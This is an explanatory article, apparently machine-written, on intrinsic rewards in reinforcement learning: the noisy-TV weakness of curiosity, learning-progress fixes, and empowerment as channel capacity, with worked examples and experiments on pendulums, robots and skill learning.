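# Empowerment, predictive information and surprise minimisation as alternatives to curiosity

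## Why look for an alternative to curiosity?

Empowerment, predictive information and surprise minimisation are three ways of giving an artificial agent something to do when nobody has set it a task. Each uses a quantity that the agent can calculate from its own experience and try to raise or lower. All three come from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, and are alternatives to curiosity, a better-known drive.

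In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the world is in some state (where the robot stands, which doors are open). The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, and it learns by adjusting the policy to increase its total reward over the long run. Its observation is what its sensors pick up, which is often only part of the state. Many agents also have a model, a program that predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action.

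Designers usually write a reward to fit a task, such as points in a game. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) calls this kind of reward extrinsic. An intrinsic reward is computed from the agent's own observations, actions and model, without regard to success at an outside task. The survey illustrates the difference with two students doing mathematics homework, one because it is interesting and the other for the grade. Intrinsic rewards are useful when extrinsic rewards are rare. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross rooms and reach objects before scoring anything, and an agent that tries actions at random almost never gets that far, so it has nothing to learn from.

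Prediction-error curiosity gives an agent an intrinsic reward equal to its model's error in predicting what comes next. This works surprisingly well, but it is well known for also rewarding the agent for observing unpredictable noise. We need four definitions to show exactly how large this weakness is.

### Four quantities in bits

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to what the agent then observed. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If a model gave heads a probability of one half and heads came up, the surprisal is 1 bit. If the model had given heads a probability of one eighth, the surprisal would be 3 bits, and if it had given heads a probability of 1, the surprisal would be zero.

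Entropy is the average surprisal of a random variable under its true probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die about 2.58 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because most flips turn out as expected.

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once Y is known. If someone rolls a fair die and reports only that the number is even, three faces remain possible and the uncertainty drops from 2.58 bits to 1.58, so the report provides 1 bit of information. Independent variables have zero mutual information.

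A channel is anything that turns an input into an output, reliably or not, and its capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output over all ways of choosing the input. Suppose a panel has two buttons, each of which lights its own lamp. Someone who presses the left button nine times in ten sends only 0.47 bits per press through the panel. Using both buttons equally often sends 1 bit per press, which is the maximum, so the capacity is 1 bit. If the lamps flicker at random regardless of which button is pressed, the capacity is zero, even though the lamps still have plenty of entropy.

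### The noisy TV

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) is the largest early test of pure curiosity. The reward was the surprisal of the next observation, given the current observation and the action. In practice, the researchers used the squared distance between the predicted and actual features of the next observation, where features are a compressed description of the image. They used features because predicting raw pixels performed badly in every environment tested.

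They ran such agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, with no score and no signal that a game had ended. With the best-performing features, the agents collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. *Breakout*, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, illustrates why. The pattern of bricks becomes harder to predict as more are knocked out, so the reward favours hitting bricks. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the model already predicts well, so the reward also favours staying alive.

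If a television in the room shows one of eight pictures at random at every step, the best possible model gives each picture a probability of one eighth. The surprisal is then 3 bits whichever picture appears, so an agent watching the television receives 3 bits of reward per step forever. With a worse model, the average reward is higher. An unexplored corridor may give more reward at first, but that reward shrinks as the model learns the corridor, and the television eventually becomes the most rewarding place in the building. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. A noisy TV is any source of unpredictable, meaningless observations, such as repeated coin flips, that captures an agent rewarded for prediction error.

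Burda and colleagues had not seen the effect in their games, so they tried to produce it in a maze of nine rooms with an outside reward only in the farthest one. An agent with that reward alone never found the goal, while an agent with curiosity added typically learned to reach it every time. When they added a television and an action that changed the channel at random, the curious agents learned drastically more slowly, although in long enough runs they sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. Unlike the agent in the thought experiment, these agents also had an outside reward for reaching the far room.

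Prediction error can stay high even without true randomness. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists four sources of prediction error: too few similar examples so far, randomness in the thing to be predicted, a model that lacks information or is too simple, and a training process that fails to find the best model available. Only the first is a good reason to explore. Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more data would remove it and aleatoric if no amount of data would. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error is rewarded for both kinds.

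Curiosity should reduce an agent's uncertainty about how the world works, rather than about its present state. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent rewarded for the information each observation gives it about the present state of the world. If the agent throws a fair die, it receives a reward of 2.58 bits per throw indefinitely, because it doesn't know the face until the die lands. Yet the hundredth throw teaches it nothing that would help it predict the next.

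### Repairs to curiosity

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) described the best-known fix for this problem, a controller that tries to bring about situations where it expects, from experience, to learn something. Its reward is the change over time in the reliability of the model's predictions, now known as learning progress. Schmidhuber tested the system in an artificial environment with random elements and reported that it could outperform earlier systems, which trained their models by methods such as random search. He later dated the reward for errors to 1990 and the reward for improvements to 1991.

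*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) gives formulas for both rewards. The original reward is e(θ before training), and learning progress, in its simplest one-step form, is e(θ before training) − e(θ after training). Here e(θ) is the error of a model with parameters θ on the transition the agent has just made. Learning progress is close to zero in front of the television, because the error stays the same, and in a corridor the model already knows, because the error is small both before and after training. As a result, "both the totally predictable and the fundamentally unpredictable will get boring" (*Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time*, 2022).

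So the matter was settled in principle in 1991, but progress is hard to measure. A single before-and-after comparison is noisy. The model is also tested on the same picture it has just trained on, so its score can improve slightly even when there is nothing to learn.

One later approach is to predict only what the agent's actions affect. A network learns to infer which action came between two successive observations, and the agent then predicts that network's internal features. These features leave out a television that runs by itself, because it gives no clue to the action. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that this defence fails if the agent has a remote control, as Burda and colleagues in effect gave it, because the noise then depends on the action. The paper instead estimates how noisy each transition is and subtracts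 the estimate from the prediction error. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) separates noise from novelty by adding to the agent's model a representation formed after the event. Another approach trains several models at once and rewards their disagreement, which takes more computation.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to learning progress and tried to measure it better. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, trains two networks. One predicts the next observation. The other predicts how large an error the first network would have made before its latest update. The reward is the predicted old error minus the actual new error, both on a logarithmic scale. The noisy television produces the same average error before and after the update, so its reward averages zero.

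Hou and colleagues predict the old error instead of keeping the old network and running it again. They prove that a comparison with any single earlier model can come out negative even when the agent has learned something, and that averaging over earlier models prevents this. Their theorem also shows that the reward is never less than a fixed multiple of the information gained and that, under a further condition, the two reach zero together. This is a bit weaker than their description of the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain. The proof also assumes well-behaved Gaussian noise, so the case for the reward depends in large part on the experiments.

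The simplest experiment uses images of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 is always followed by the same picture, and a picture of a 1 is followed by a random picture of a digit from 2 to 9, much like the eight-picture television. Under Learning Progress Monitoring, the reward for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The noise-subtracting method from 2021 took about 400 steps, and for part of that time it rewarded the two transitions differently. A third method, EDT, which rewards observations unlike those already in memory, kept giving the random transition a higher reward throughout.

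In a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, Hou and colleagues compared the methods without noise, with a wall of flickering pixels, and with an idle action that replaced the view with a random photograph. Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most places in both noisy versions, 1,434 with the wall and 1,340 with the photographs. Without noise, EDT visited slightly more, 1,276 compared with roughly 1,269 for Learning Progress Monitoring, a figure implied by the published averages.

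The drawback of robustness is clearer in their version of *MountainCar*, a small control problem with a car in a valley. Without noise, Learning Progress Monitoring covered 76.5% of the possible positions and speeds, fifth among seven methods, while disagreement among several models covered 91.2%. When they added an action that produced random observations, Learning Progress Monitoring covered 67.0% and the disagreement method 61.0%. That lead is weak evidence, because each method had only five runs and the 67.0% had a spread of nearly 15 points. The drop for curiosity with action-based features, from 90.9% to 12.8%, is much clearer.

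On Atari, Learning Progress Monitoring came first in four of six comparisons. In the games for which Hou and colleagues give figures, noise lowered its score by less than 5%. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation, which rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network, took 50 million.

Bhaskara and Wang instead estimate the floor below which the world model's error will never fall, and reward only the error above it. A second network, the critic, learns this floor. Each time the world model has trained on a transition, the critic trains on the error that remains. Because the critic pools many of these errors, its estimate is steadier than any one of them. Estimating how hard something is to predict is also easier than predicting it. In their experiment, the critic's estimate for the noisy transitions came within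 5% of the true floor by step 400 of 35,000.

That experiment uses a grid of 30 by 30 cells. In one half, each cell always shows the same pattern of 200 black-or-white pixels. In the other half, the 200 pixels are redrawn at random on every visit, with black and white equally likely. Bhaskara and Wang measured how well the model had learned the half with fixed patterns, which was the only half it could learn.

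| What the agent received a reward for | Final error on the learnable half (mean of five runs) |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.114 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.588 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.939 |
| Nothing (random walk) | 2.348 |
| Random network distillation, fed the agent's position | 2.220 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.858 |
| Same reward, with the true noise floor supplied | 1.736 |

A model that predicted "half black, half white" for every pixel would score 7.07. The agent with the prediction-error reward therefore did no better on the learnable half than a model that had learned nothing about it, because the agent stopped going there within a few thousand steps. The agent rewarded for one-step learning progress avoided this problem but still did worse than a random walk, which supports the worry about noisy measurement. The random walk is a strong baseline here because the grid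 has no walls, so it soon reaches every part. Bhaskara and Wang did not test their method on anything larger or compare it with Learning Progress Monitoring.

Noise defeats the crude version of curiosity, but the repaired versions cope with it in the tests their designers chose, though they sometimes do worse where there is no noise. Noise is therefore not grounds for abandoning curiosity. A better reason to look for alternatives is that even a repaired curiosity rewards the agent only while its model is improving. Once the agent has learned what it can about a place, it earns no reward anywhere in it, and so has no reason to prefer standing at the controls to standing in a corner. Whether that matters depends on what the agent is for. If the aim is an accurate model, it seems exactly right for the reward to stop when the model is finished. If the aim is an agent that goes on behaving usefully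 in a world it already knows, the reward has to be based on some other quantity that distinguishes good situations from bad ones, and information theory supplies at least three candidates.

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations or states, so an agent that maximises it seeks states from which its actions have the most influence on what follows. Predictive information is the mutual information between the past and future of the agent's sensor stream, so maximising it means making the stream varied yet predictable. Surprise minimisation means choosing actions that keep surprisal low under the agent's own model, which reverses the original curiosity reward.

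## What is empowerment, and how is it calculated?

Empowerment depends on an agent's current situation rather than on what the agent has just learned, so unlike a curiosity reward, it doesn't disappear once the agent has learned its environment.

### Why channel capacity?

In 2005, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, proposed empowerment as a general-purpose utility function, a formula for how good each situation is. Designers usually have to write a new one for each adaptive system they build. The problem is harsher for animals, which can't learn every danger by trying it because one wrong move can kill them, and evolution can draw on only small populations. Klyubin and colleagues guessed that a single utility function might help an individual survive in all sorts of situations. It would have to be local, so that the agent could calculate it without knowing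 the whole world, and universal, so that the same formula would work for any body.

*Empowerment*, a second paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, gives three examples of things worth seeking: sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Each one gives its owner more options. Players of the board game Othello use a similar idea, which they call mobility, when they look for positions with many available moves.

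Channel capacity measures an agent's options as the number of bits it could send through its actions to later states. Counting the available actions is the simplest measure, but unlike channel capacity, it doesn't account for different actions having the same result, or for one action having different results on different occasions. For example, an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same outcome has no control over what happens.

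Klyubin and colleagues chose to count two results as different only if the agent's own sensors pick up the difference. Turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same effect on the book, but it feels different to the reader, so the results count as different. If someone can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, that ability adds nothing to their empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can see the neuron firing.

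### The formula

The *n*-step empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max over p(a₁…aₙ) of I(A₁…Aₙ ; Sₙ | s)

Here A₁…Aₙ is a sequence of *n* actions, Sₙ is what the agent observes after the last one, and p(a₁…aₙ) is the probability of choosing each sequence. For a single action, this becomes E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s), where S′ is the next state or observation. Empowerment is measured in bits and depends on the state, the available actions and how the world responds, but not, as Belikov points out, on the agent's policy.

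Jung, Polani and Stone, in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), show why the maximum matters. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, where 99 lead to one outcome and one leads to another. If the agent chooses each action equally often, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, because the second outcome rarely happens. The maximum, or capacity, is 1 bit, which the agent reaches by choosing the odd action half the time. Capacity is the right measure if we want to know how many distinct outcomes the agent can bring about.

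*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes these probabilities as "a device for scoring the state"; the agent doesn't use them to choose its actions. An agent that maximises empowerment usually looks one step ahead. It predicts the state each available action would lead to, calculates that state's empowerment, and takes the action with the highest value. If an action could lead to several states, the agent averages their empowerment.

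There are two ways to split the mutual information into entropies:

- I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s). The first term is high when many different outcomes can follow. The second is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known, so subtracting it penalises randomness.
- I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s). The first term is high when the agent uses many different actions. The second is the uncertainty about which action it took once the outcome is known, so subtracting it penalises actions whose effects look alike.

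Both versions give the same number. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes the two ingredients as the variety of outcomes and their controllability. An agent needs both to be empowered. A slot machine produces varied outcomes that the player can't control, while a lever that always does the same thing is predictable but offers no variety.

### Without noise, count the reachable states

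In a deterministic world, each action sequence has exactly one outcome, so H(S′ | A, s) is zero. Empowerment is then the maximum entropy of the outcomes, which occurs when all of them are equally likely. This equals log₂ of the number of different states the agent can reach.

Suppose an agent on an open grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay where it is. Two steps give 5 × 5 = 25 action sequences, but many of these end in the same cell, as left then up and up then left do. Only 13 different cells are reachable, so the two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the directions and only 6 cells are reachable. Empowerment there is 2.58 bits, so an agent maximising it would leave the corner.

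The grid also shows the effect of maximising over probabilities. If the agent chose evenly among its 25 sequences, it would end up where it started one time in five, because five sequences lead back there, and the mutual information would be only 3.54 bits. To reach 3.70 bits, it has to give each of the 13 cells the same total probability. Split equally, that gives each of the five returning sequences a probability of 1/65.

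Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid and calculated empowerment five steps ahead. Without the box, the agent can reach 61 cells, which is 5.93 bits. A fixed box obstructs the agent, lowering empowerment near it to as little as 5.86 bits, or 58 cells. If the agent can push the box and see where it ends up, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits close to the box, because the same final cell now counts several times, once for each place the box might be. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. They used the same formula each time and did not have to tell the agent that boxes matter.

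Another test used a maze of 10 by 10 cells, where the number of cells reachable within five steps ranged from 11 to 46. With ten steps, the cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. This is useful because the agent learned something about the layout of the whole maze by looking only ten steps ahead. It can't hold in every environment, though, because something very different may lie just past the last step.

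If a predator eats the agent, its later actions have no effect, so its empowerment falls to zero. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to stay alive, even without an explicit reward for survival.

### With noise, outcomes overlap

Counting outcomes no longer works once an action can have more than one result. Suppose a panel has two buttons and two lights, and each button lights its own light 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. The agent can still reach two outcomes, but it can't choose between them reliably. If it presses both buttons equally often, the uncertainty about which light comes on is 1 bit. Knowing which button it pressed reduces that uncertainty to 0.47 bits, the same as for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the empowerment.

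If the wrong light comes on half the time, the empowerment is zero, like the capacity of the lamps that flickered at random.

These cases are easy because the two buttons are equally good, so pressing them equally often is best. Usually the best probabilities aren't obvious. The standard way to find them is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which two information theorists published separately in 1972. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a review of the field's first eight years, lay out how it works for an agent:

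1. Start with any probabilities for the actions, as long as none of them is zero. Equal ones will do.
2. Work out how often each outcome would then occur overall.
3. For each action, measure how far its own outcomes differ from this overall mixture. The measure is the average of log₂ of (the outcome's probability under this action ÷ its probability in the mixture), and it comes out in bits.
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its number of bits, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
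5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the average number of bits across the actions barely changes. That average is the empowerment.

This favours actions with distinctive results. For example, suppose the left button always lights the left light, but the right button is faulty and lights the right light only half the time and the left light otherwise.

| Round | Probability of pressing left / right | Distinctiveness of left / right (bits) | Estimated empowerment (bits) |
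|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.415 / 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.536 / 0.464 | 0.381 / 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.559 / 0.441 | 0.359 / 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.600 / 0.400 | 0.322 / 0.322 | 0.322 |

The algorithm moves probability towards the reliable button. As the agent presses that button more often, the button's results differ less from the overall mix of results. The probabilities settle when both buttons' results differ from that mix by the same amount.

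### Why the cost explodes

The algorithm treats every sequence of actions as a separate input. With five actions there are 25 sequences of two steps, 3,125 of five steps, almost 10 million of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty steps. In each round, the algorithm goes through every sequence and all its possible outcomes, and the whole calculation must be repeated for every state the agent is considering moving to.

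In a deterministic world, a quicker method is to build up the set of reachable states one step at a time, ignoring how the agent got to each one. On the open grid, those 10 million action sequences reach only 221 cells. This shortcut doesn't work in a noisy world, because the calculation then needs the probabilities of the outcomes as well as a list of them.

Salge and colleagues describe a compromise called impoverished empowerment. The agent considers all short action sequences, keeps the few that contribute most to empowerment, and extends only those. This makes longer horizons feasible, but the result is approximate. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) judged Blahut-Arimoto too computationally demanding for a robot to run while operating, even for a single state. Most later work estimates empowerment with neural networks instead.

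### Choosing in advance or reacting

The original definition is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions at the start and observes only the end result. Real agents usually observe as they act, so closed-loop empowerment lets later actions depend on what the agent has observed so far.

Open-loop empowerment can be zero even when closed-loop empowerment is not. Suppose that, just before the agent's last action, a coin toss decides which of two buttons turns on which of two lights. The agent can see the coin, but the final observation shows only the lights. If the agent has to choose its button before the toss, each light comes on half the time whichever button it chose, so its open-loop empowerment is zero. If it can look at the coin first, it can choose which light comes on, so its closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit. Being able to react never lowers empowerment,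 because the agent can always ignore what it sees.

Philippe Capdepuy used directed information to handle the closed-loop case. At each step, it adds the information that the actions so far give about the newest observation, beyond what earlier observations gave. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) treats this as the better starting point because it covers both kinds of agent. In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected that including feedback would make little difference in most situations and would require much more computation. The coin example shows that feedback can matter, but the example is artificial. In practice, how much feedback matters depends on how much happens between one action and the next.

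### Control an agent has and control it uses

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential from effective empowerment, a distinction it credits to Capdepuy. Potential empowerment, the quantity Klyubin and colleagues defined, is the most control available from a state, regardless of what the agent currently does there. Effective empowerment is the control that a particular set of behaviours exerts from that state, so it can equal potential empowerment but never exceed it. For example, someone who always presses the left button on a working two-button panel has 1 bit of potential empowerment and zero effective empowerment.

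Ji and colleagues define both in terms of skills. Each skill is a learned behaviour, selected by a code given to the policy. Their channel runs from the code to a state that the agent visits later, so effective empowerment measures how well someone could guess the code from that state. The measure is closed-loop because each skill can react to what happens along the way. The number of steps isn't fixed, because the later state comes from a random moment in the future, with nearer moments more likely.

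The two quantities lead to different behaviour. Ji and colleagues use the example of a hill that is easier to go down than up. An agent that seeks potential empowerment climbs to the top and stays there, because it can go down any way from there. An agent that starts at the top and maximises effective empowerment exercises its control by learning a set of skills that take it down in different directions. Many papers call both quantities "empowerment", although most skill-learning methods maximise only the effective kind.

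They also explain the maze results. From a given starting state, each skill leads to its own pattern of future visits, and some patterns are easier to tell apart than others. Ji and colleagues prove that potential empowerment is the radius, in bits, of the set of reachable patterns. In the small example in the table above, both buttons are 0.322 bits from the mixture at the limit, and that shared distance is the capacity. A highly empowered state is therefore central in the sense that very different futures can all be reached from it.

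For worlds with a finite number of states, they prove that such a state also guarantees some ability to adapt to a task specified later, provided the possible tasks are spread evenly in all directions. The guarantee fails in continuous worlds, where a state can have unlimited empowerment and still barely help with a later task.

### Continuous worlds

Motors and joints move continuously. If a motor accepts any real number and a sensor reads the result exactly, a single push can convey a number with unlimited decimal places, so the channel capacity is infinite. Any useful calculation must therefore assume some noise that blurs nearby outcomes together and some limit on how hard the agent can push.

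A continuous range can be divided into bins, but this can make an agent's control seem to differ between positions when it doesn't. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, while the calculation rounds its position to the nearest whole number. The agent seems to have more control at 1.5 than at 1.0, because a small step from 1.5 can take it across a rounding boundary. Jung and colleagues avoided bins by randomly sampling outcomes, but this was too slow to run while the agent was acting.

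Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, use a faster method. It works for agents that can push only weakly, and it has four steps:

1. Predict the path that the system would follow if the agent did nothing.
2. Work out how far a small push at each moment would shift the state later on. This takes only derivatives and the chain rule, and the answers go into a table called the sensitivity matrix.
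3. Treat the shift in the state as this matrix multiplied by the pushes, plus Gaussian noise. A standard piece of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, then separates the system into independent channels. Each has a gain g, which is how much it amplifies a push.
4. Divide the agent's limited power among the channels. The best division, known as water-filling, gives power to the channel with the highest gain until the next-best channel offers an equal return, then shares it between the two, and so on.

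If the noise has a variance of 1, a channel with gain g and power P carries ½ log₂(1 + g²P) bits, and the empowerment is the sum over the channels. With a power of 3, a channel with a gain of 1 carries 1 bit, and a channel with a gain of 3 carries 2.4 bits. Tiomkin et al. and Salge et al. both print the singular value, g, where the standard formula has g².

Salge and two co-authors had already treated control as a Gaussian channel in 2012, and *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) gave an efficient method for linear systems. Tiomkin and colleagues mainly add an explanation. The calculation depends on the system only through its sensitivity matrix, so an agent with weak motors that maximises empowerment seeks states where a small push makes a large difference later. Physicists have long studied this property using Lyapunov exponents, which measure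 how fast a small disturbance grows or shrinks. Tiomkin and colleagues show that a version of these exponents, restricted to disturbances the agent can cause, is a special case of their generalised empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses the same method as the starting point for groups of agents.

### Balancing a pendulum without a task reward

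Gravity pulls a hanging pendulum back after a push, but carries an upright one further in the direction of the push. If the pendulum is one metre long, a small push changes its angle about 2.3 times as much in half a second when it starts upright as when it starts hanging. An agent with a weak motor therefore has more empowerment when the pendulum is upright.

Tiomkin and colleagues started the pendulum at the bottom with a motor limited to a torque of 1 newton metre in either direction. The agent looked half a second ahead and always chose the torque that led to the next state with the highest empowerment. It pushed as hard as it could until the pendulum had enough energy to reach the top, which took about 13 seconds, and then held it there with tiny corrections. With two variants of the measure, including the one based on Lyapunov exponents, it took about 10 seconds. The method also balanced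 a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, and a pole on a moving cart.

It is a bit surprising that such a short-sighted method works, since always choosing the best next state is a good way to get stuck on a minor peak. An agent in a maze can get stuck like this because it can stay in any cell. Salge and colleagues, who had seen similar swing-ups, point out that a moving pendulum can't stop where it is. Its momentum carries it through less empowered states to better ones.

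These agents had no task reward, as claimed, because nobody told them that upright was good. But Tiomkin and colleagues helped them a lot by giving them the exact equations of motion, which a learning agent would have to discover. The method needs these equations only near the agent's current path, and the researchers expect that it could estimate them from data. The experiments show single successful runs, without a comparison against an agent trained in the ordinary way.

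The choice of settings also matters. When Salge and colleagues gave the motor more power, the pendulum sometimes stayed at the bottom. With little power, almost all of it goes to the channel with the highest gain, which favours the upright position. With more power, the other channels also contribute, and hanging down can have more empowerment. An agent with a strong motor can force its way from the bottom to any position, so it doesn't need to balance to keep its options open. The pendulum balances only when the upright position has the most empowerment, which depends partly on the motor power the designer chooses.

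## How do learning agents maximise empowerment, and what do they do?

An agent learning about a large world has neither the exact equations of motion that the pendulum agents used nor enough time to run Blahut-Arimoto. Many learning agents instead train a neural network to predict which action the agent took from what happened afterwards. If the predictions are accurate, the agent's actions must have had recognisable effects.

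### Guessing the action from its outcome

The method starts from the second way of splitting the mutual information, H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s). Writing each entropy as an average surprisal gives

I(A; S′ | s) = average of [log p(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's policy gave to the action it took, which the agent knows. The other term, p(a | s, s′), is the true probability of that action given the outcome. The agent doesn't know this one, so it trains a network, q, to estimate it from recent experience. Its reward is then

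r = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

This reward is high when the action is hard to predict beforehand but easy to identify afterwards. An agent that always does the same thing gets no reward, and neither does one whose actions have no visible effect.

Belikov derives how the reward relates to the true mutual information:

average r = I(A; S′ | s) − D

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over outcomes. It measures the extra surprisal that comes from using the network's probabilities instead of the true ones. D can't be negative, because no other probabilities give a lower average surprisal than the true ones. The average reward therefore never exceeds the mutual information, which in turn never exceeds the empowerment:

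average r ≤ I(A; S′ | s) ≤ E(s)

Researchers call this a variational lower bound. The first two quantities are equal when the network's probabilities are exact, and the last two are equal when the policy's action probabilities are optimal.

On the panel whose buttons turn on the wrong light 10% of the time, empowerment is 0.53 bits. If the network gives a probability of 90% to the button that matches the light, the average reward is also 0.53 bits. A single press can earn more than that, since the agent gets 0.85 bits when the expected light comes on and loses 2.32 when the other one does. If the network is overconfident and gives 99%, the average drops to 0.32 bits, and if it gives 50%, the average is zero. The guarantee that the average won't exceed the empowerment holds only for fresh experience. A network that has memorised its training examples can make the agent's control look greater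 than it is.

Predicting the next state from the action would also work, but Belikov notes that this is usually harder. From the middle of a grid, an agent can move to four cells, so a forward model has to represent four possibilities. Once the agent has moved, only one action could have taken it from the old cell to the new one.

### From actions to skills

Rewarding one step at a time can miss control that takes several steps. In an example adapted from Belikov, an agent makes two choices between 0 and 1, and a light comes on at the end only if the choices differ. If the agent makes each choice at random, neither choice on its own provides any information about the light, so the one-step rewards average zero. Together, the two choices determine the light completely, which is 1 bit of control.

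If an agent reacts to what it sees, calculating the probability of a whole action sequence requires averaging over everything the agent might have observed along the way. Skills avoid this by having the network predict a code instead of the sequence. The program draws a code z at random, the agent acts on that code for a while, and the network predicts the code from the starting state s₀ and a later state s₊. The reward becomes log q(z | s₀, s₊) − log p(z). The designer chooses p(z), so the agent doesn't have to estimate it. With eight equally likely skills, the average reward is at most 3 bits.

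*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all four who wrote *The Geometry of Empowerment*, describes how earlier researchers used these ideas. In 2015, Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Jimenez Rezende applied the bound to deep learning, with a network that reconstructed a fixed sequence of actions from its final state. In 2016, variational intrinsic control replaced fixed sequences with skills that could react. DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need", 2019) recognised each skill from the states it visited. LatentGCE (2021) instead learned a compressed description of the world in which actions pass through a linear channel with Gaussian noise, so that a formula gave the capacity directly.

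Skill-learning methods like DIAYN raise only effective empowerment, usually from roughly the same starting place in every episode. They don't train the agent to seek empowered states, so an agent that starts in a cramped corner isn't rewarded for leaving it. To make it leave, the designer has to reward it for reaching states with high potential empowerment. Mohamed and Rezende's method and LatentGCE both do this, but their designers demonstrated them only in simple worlds.

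### Two policies, one to measure and one to move

Ji and colleagues noticed that a skill learner produces the number that an empowerment seeker needs. If an agent can carry out many distinguishable skills from a state, then the state's empowerment must be at least that high. Their method, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), therefore trains a skill policy to measure states and a second policy, here called the seeking policy, to reach the good ones. It repeats these steps:

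1. The seeking policy controls the agent for the first 100 steps of an episode. The state it reaches becomes s₀.
2. The program draws a random skill code, and the skill policy follows it for the rest of the episode. This lasts 300 steps in the robot tasks and up to 900 in the game described below.
3. A classifier learns to recognise the code. It receives s₀ and a later state, and has to pick the true code out of a batch of alternatives.
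4. The skill policy trains on the classifier's score, which makes its skills easier to tell apart.
5. To estimate a state's empowerment, the program draws eight new codes and averages the scores that the skill policy expects to earn with them from that state.
6. The seeking policy trains with this estimate as its reward.

Ji and colleagues prove that the skills would never become less distinguishable from one round to the next if the classifier were perfect and every policy update were a true improvement. They credit this result to the work on variational intrinsic control and acknowledge that the assumptions fail with real neural networks, so the case for SEE depends on experiments.

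The method also relies on its designers to choose which parts of the world count as outcomes. In the robot tasks, they add noise to the states that the classifier sees, because otherwise tiny movements can earn high scores. The full skill reward includes a term that turns the classifier's raw score into a proper probability, but this term discourages exploration, so the designers of SEE leave it out for the first 30% of training, phase it in over the next 50%, and use it in full for the last 20%.

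### Robots and a survival game

Ji and colleagues tested SEE on three simulated robot tasks. In the first, a four-legged "ant" robot shares a walled arena with a ball, and all 42 measurements of the scene count as outcomes. Under the seeking policy, the ant walked to the middle of the arena, and the skills then took it in different directions. In the second, only the ball's position counts as an outcome. The ant went to the ball under the seeking policy, then used the skills to kick and dribble it in different directions. In the third, a gripper moved behind three cubes and stayed there until the skills made it knock them in different directions.

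Ji and colleagues compared SEE with LatentGCE and with Mohamed and Rezende's method, neither of which did well. The LatentGCE agent barely moved in the arena, and when it did reach the ball in the second task, it kicked it into a corner, where it could do little more with it. Mohamed and Rezende's method was unstable, and its agent mostly stood still in both ant tasks. With both methods, the agent disturbed the cubes but didn't stay near them. Full public code for these methods wasn't available, so Ji and colleagues wrote their own versions and checked them on a pendulum and on a ball in a box. LatentGCE found the most empowered states there and the older method did not, which matched the published LatentGCE results.

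Three changes to SEE show which parts matter, although each altered version had only three training runs.

- When the two policies trained in separate episodes, the seeking policy no longer reached the middle of the arena or the cubes. The skill policy was learning about the starting area, so it couldn't measure the places the seeking policy needed to know about.
- SEE's classifier compares two states by subtracting a learned description of one from that of the other. A more flexible classifier did worse. In the task where only the ball counts, it moved the ball into just 280 of the arena's 576 squares, compared with 539 for the standard version.
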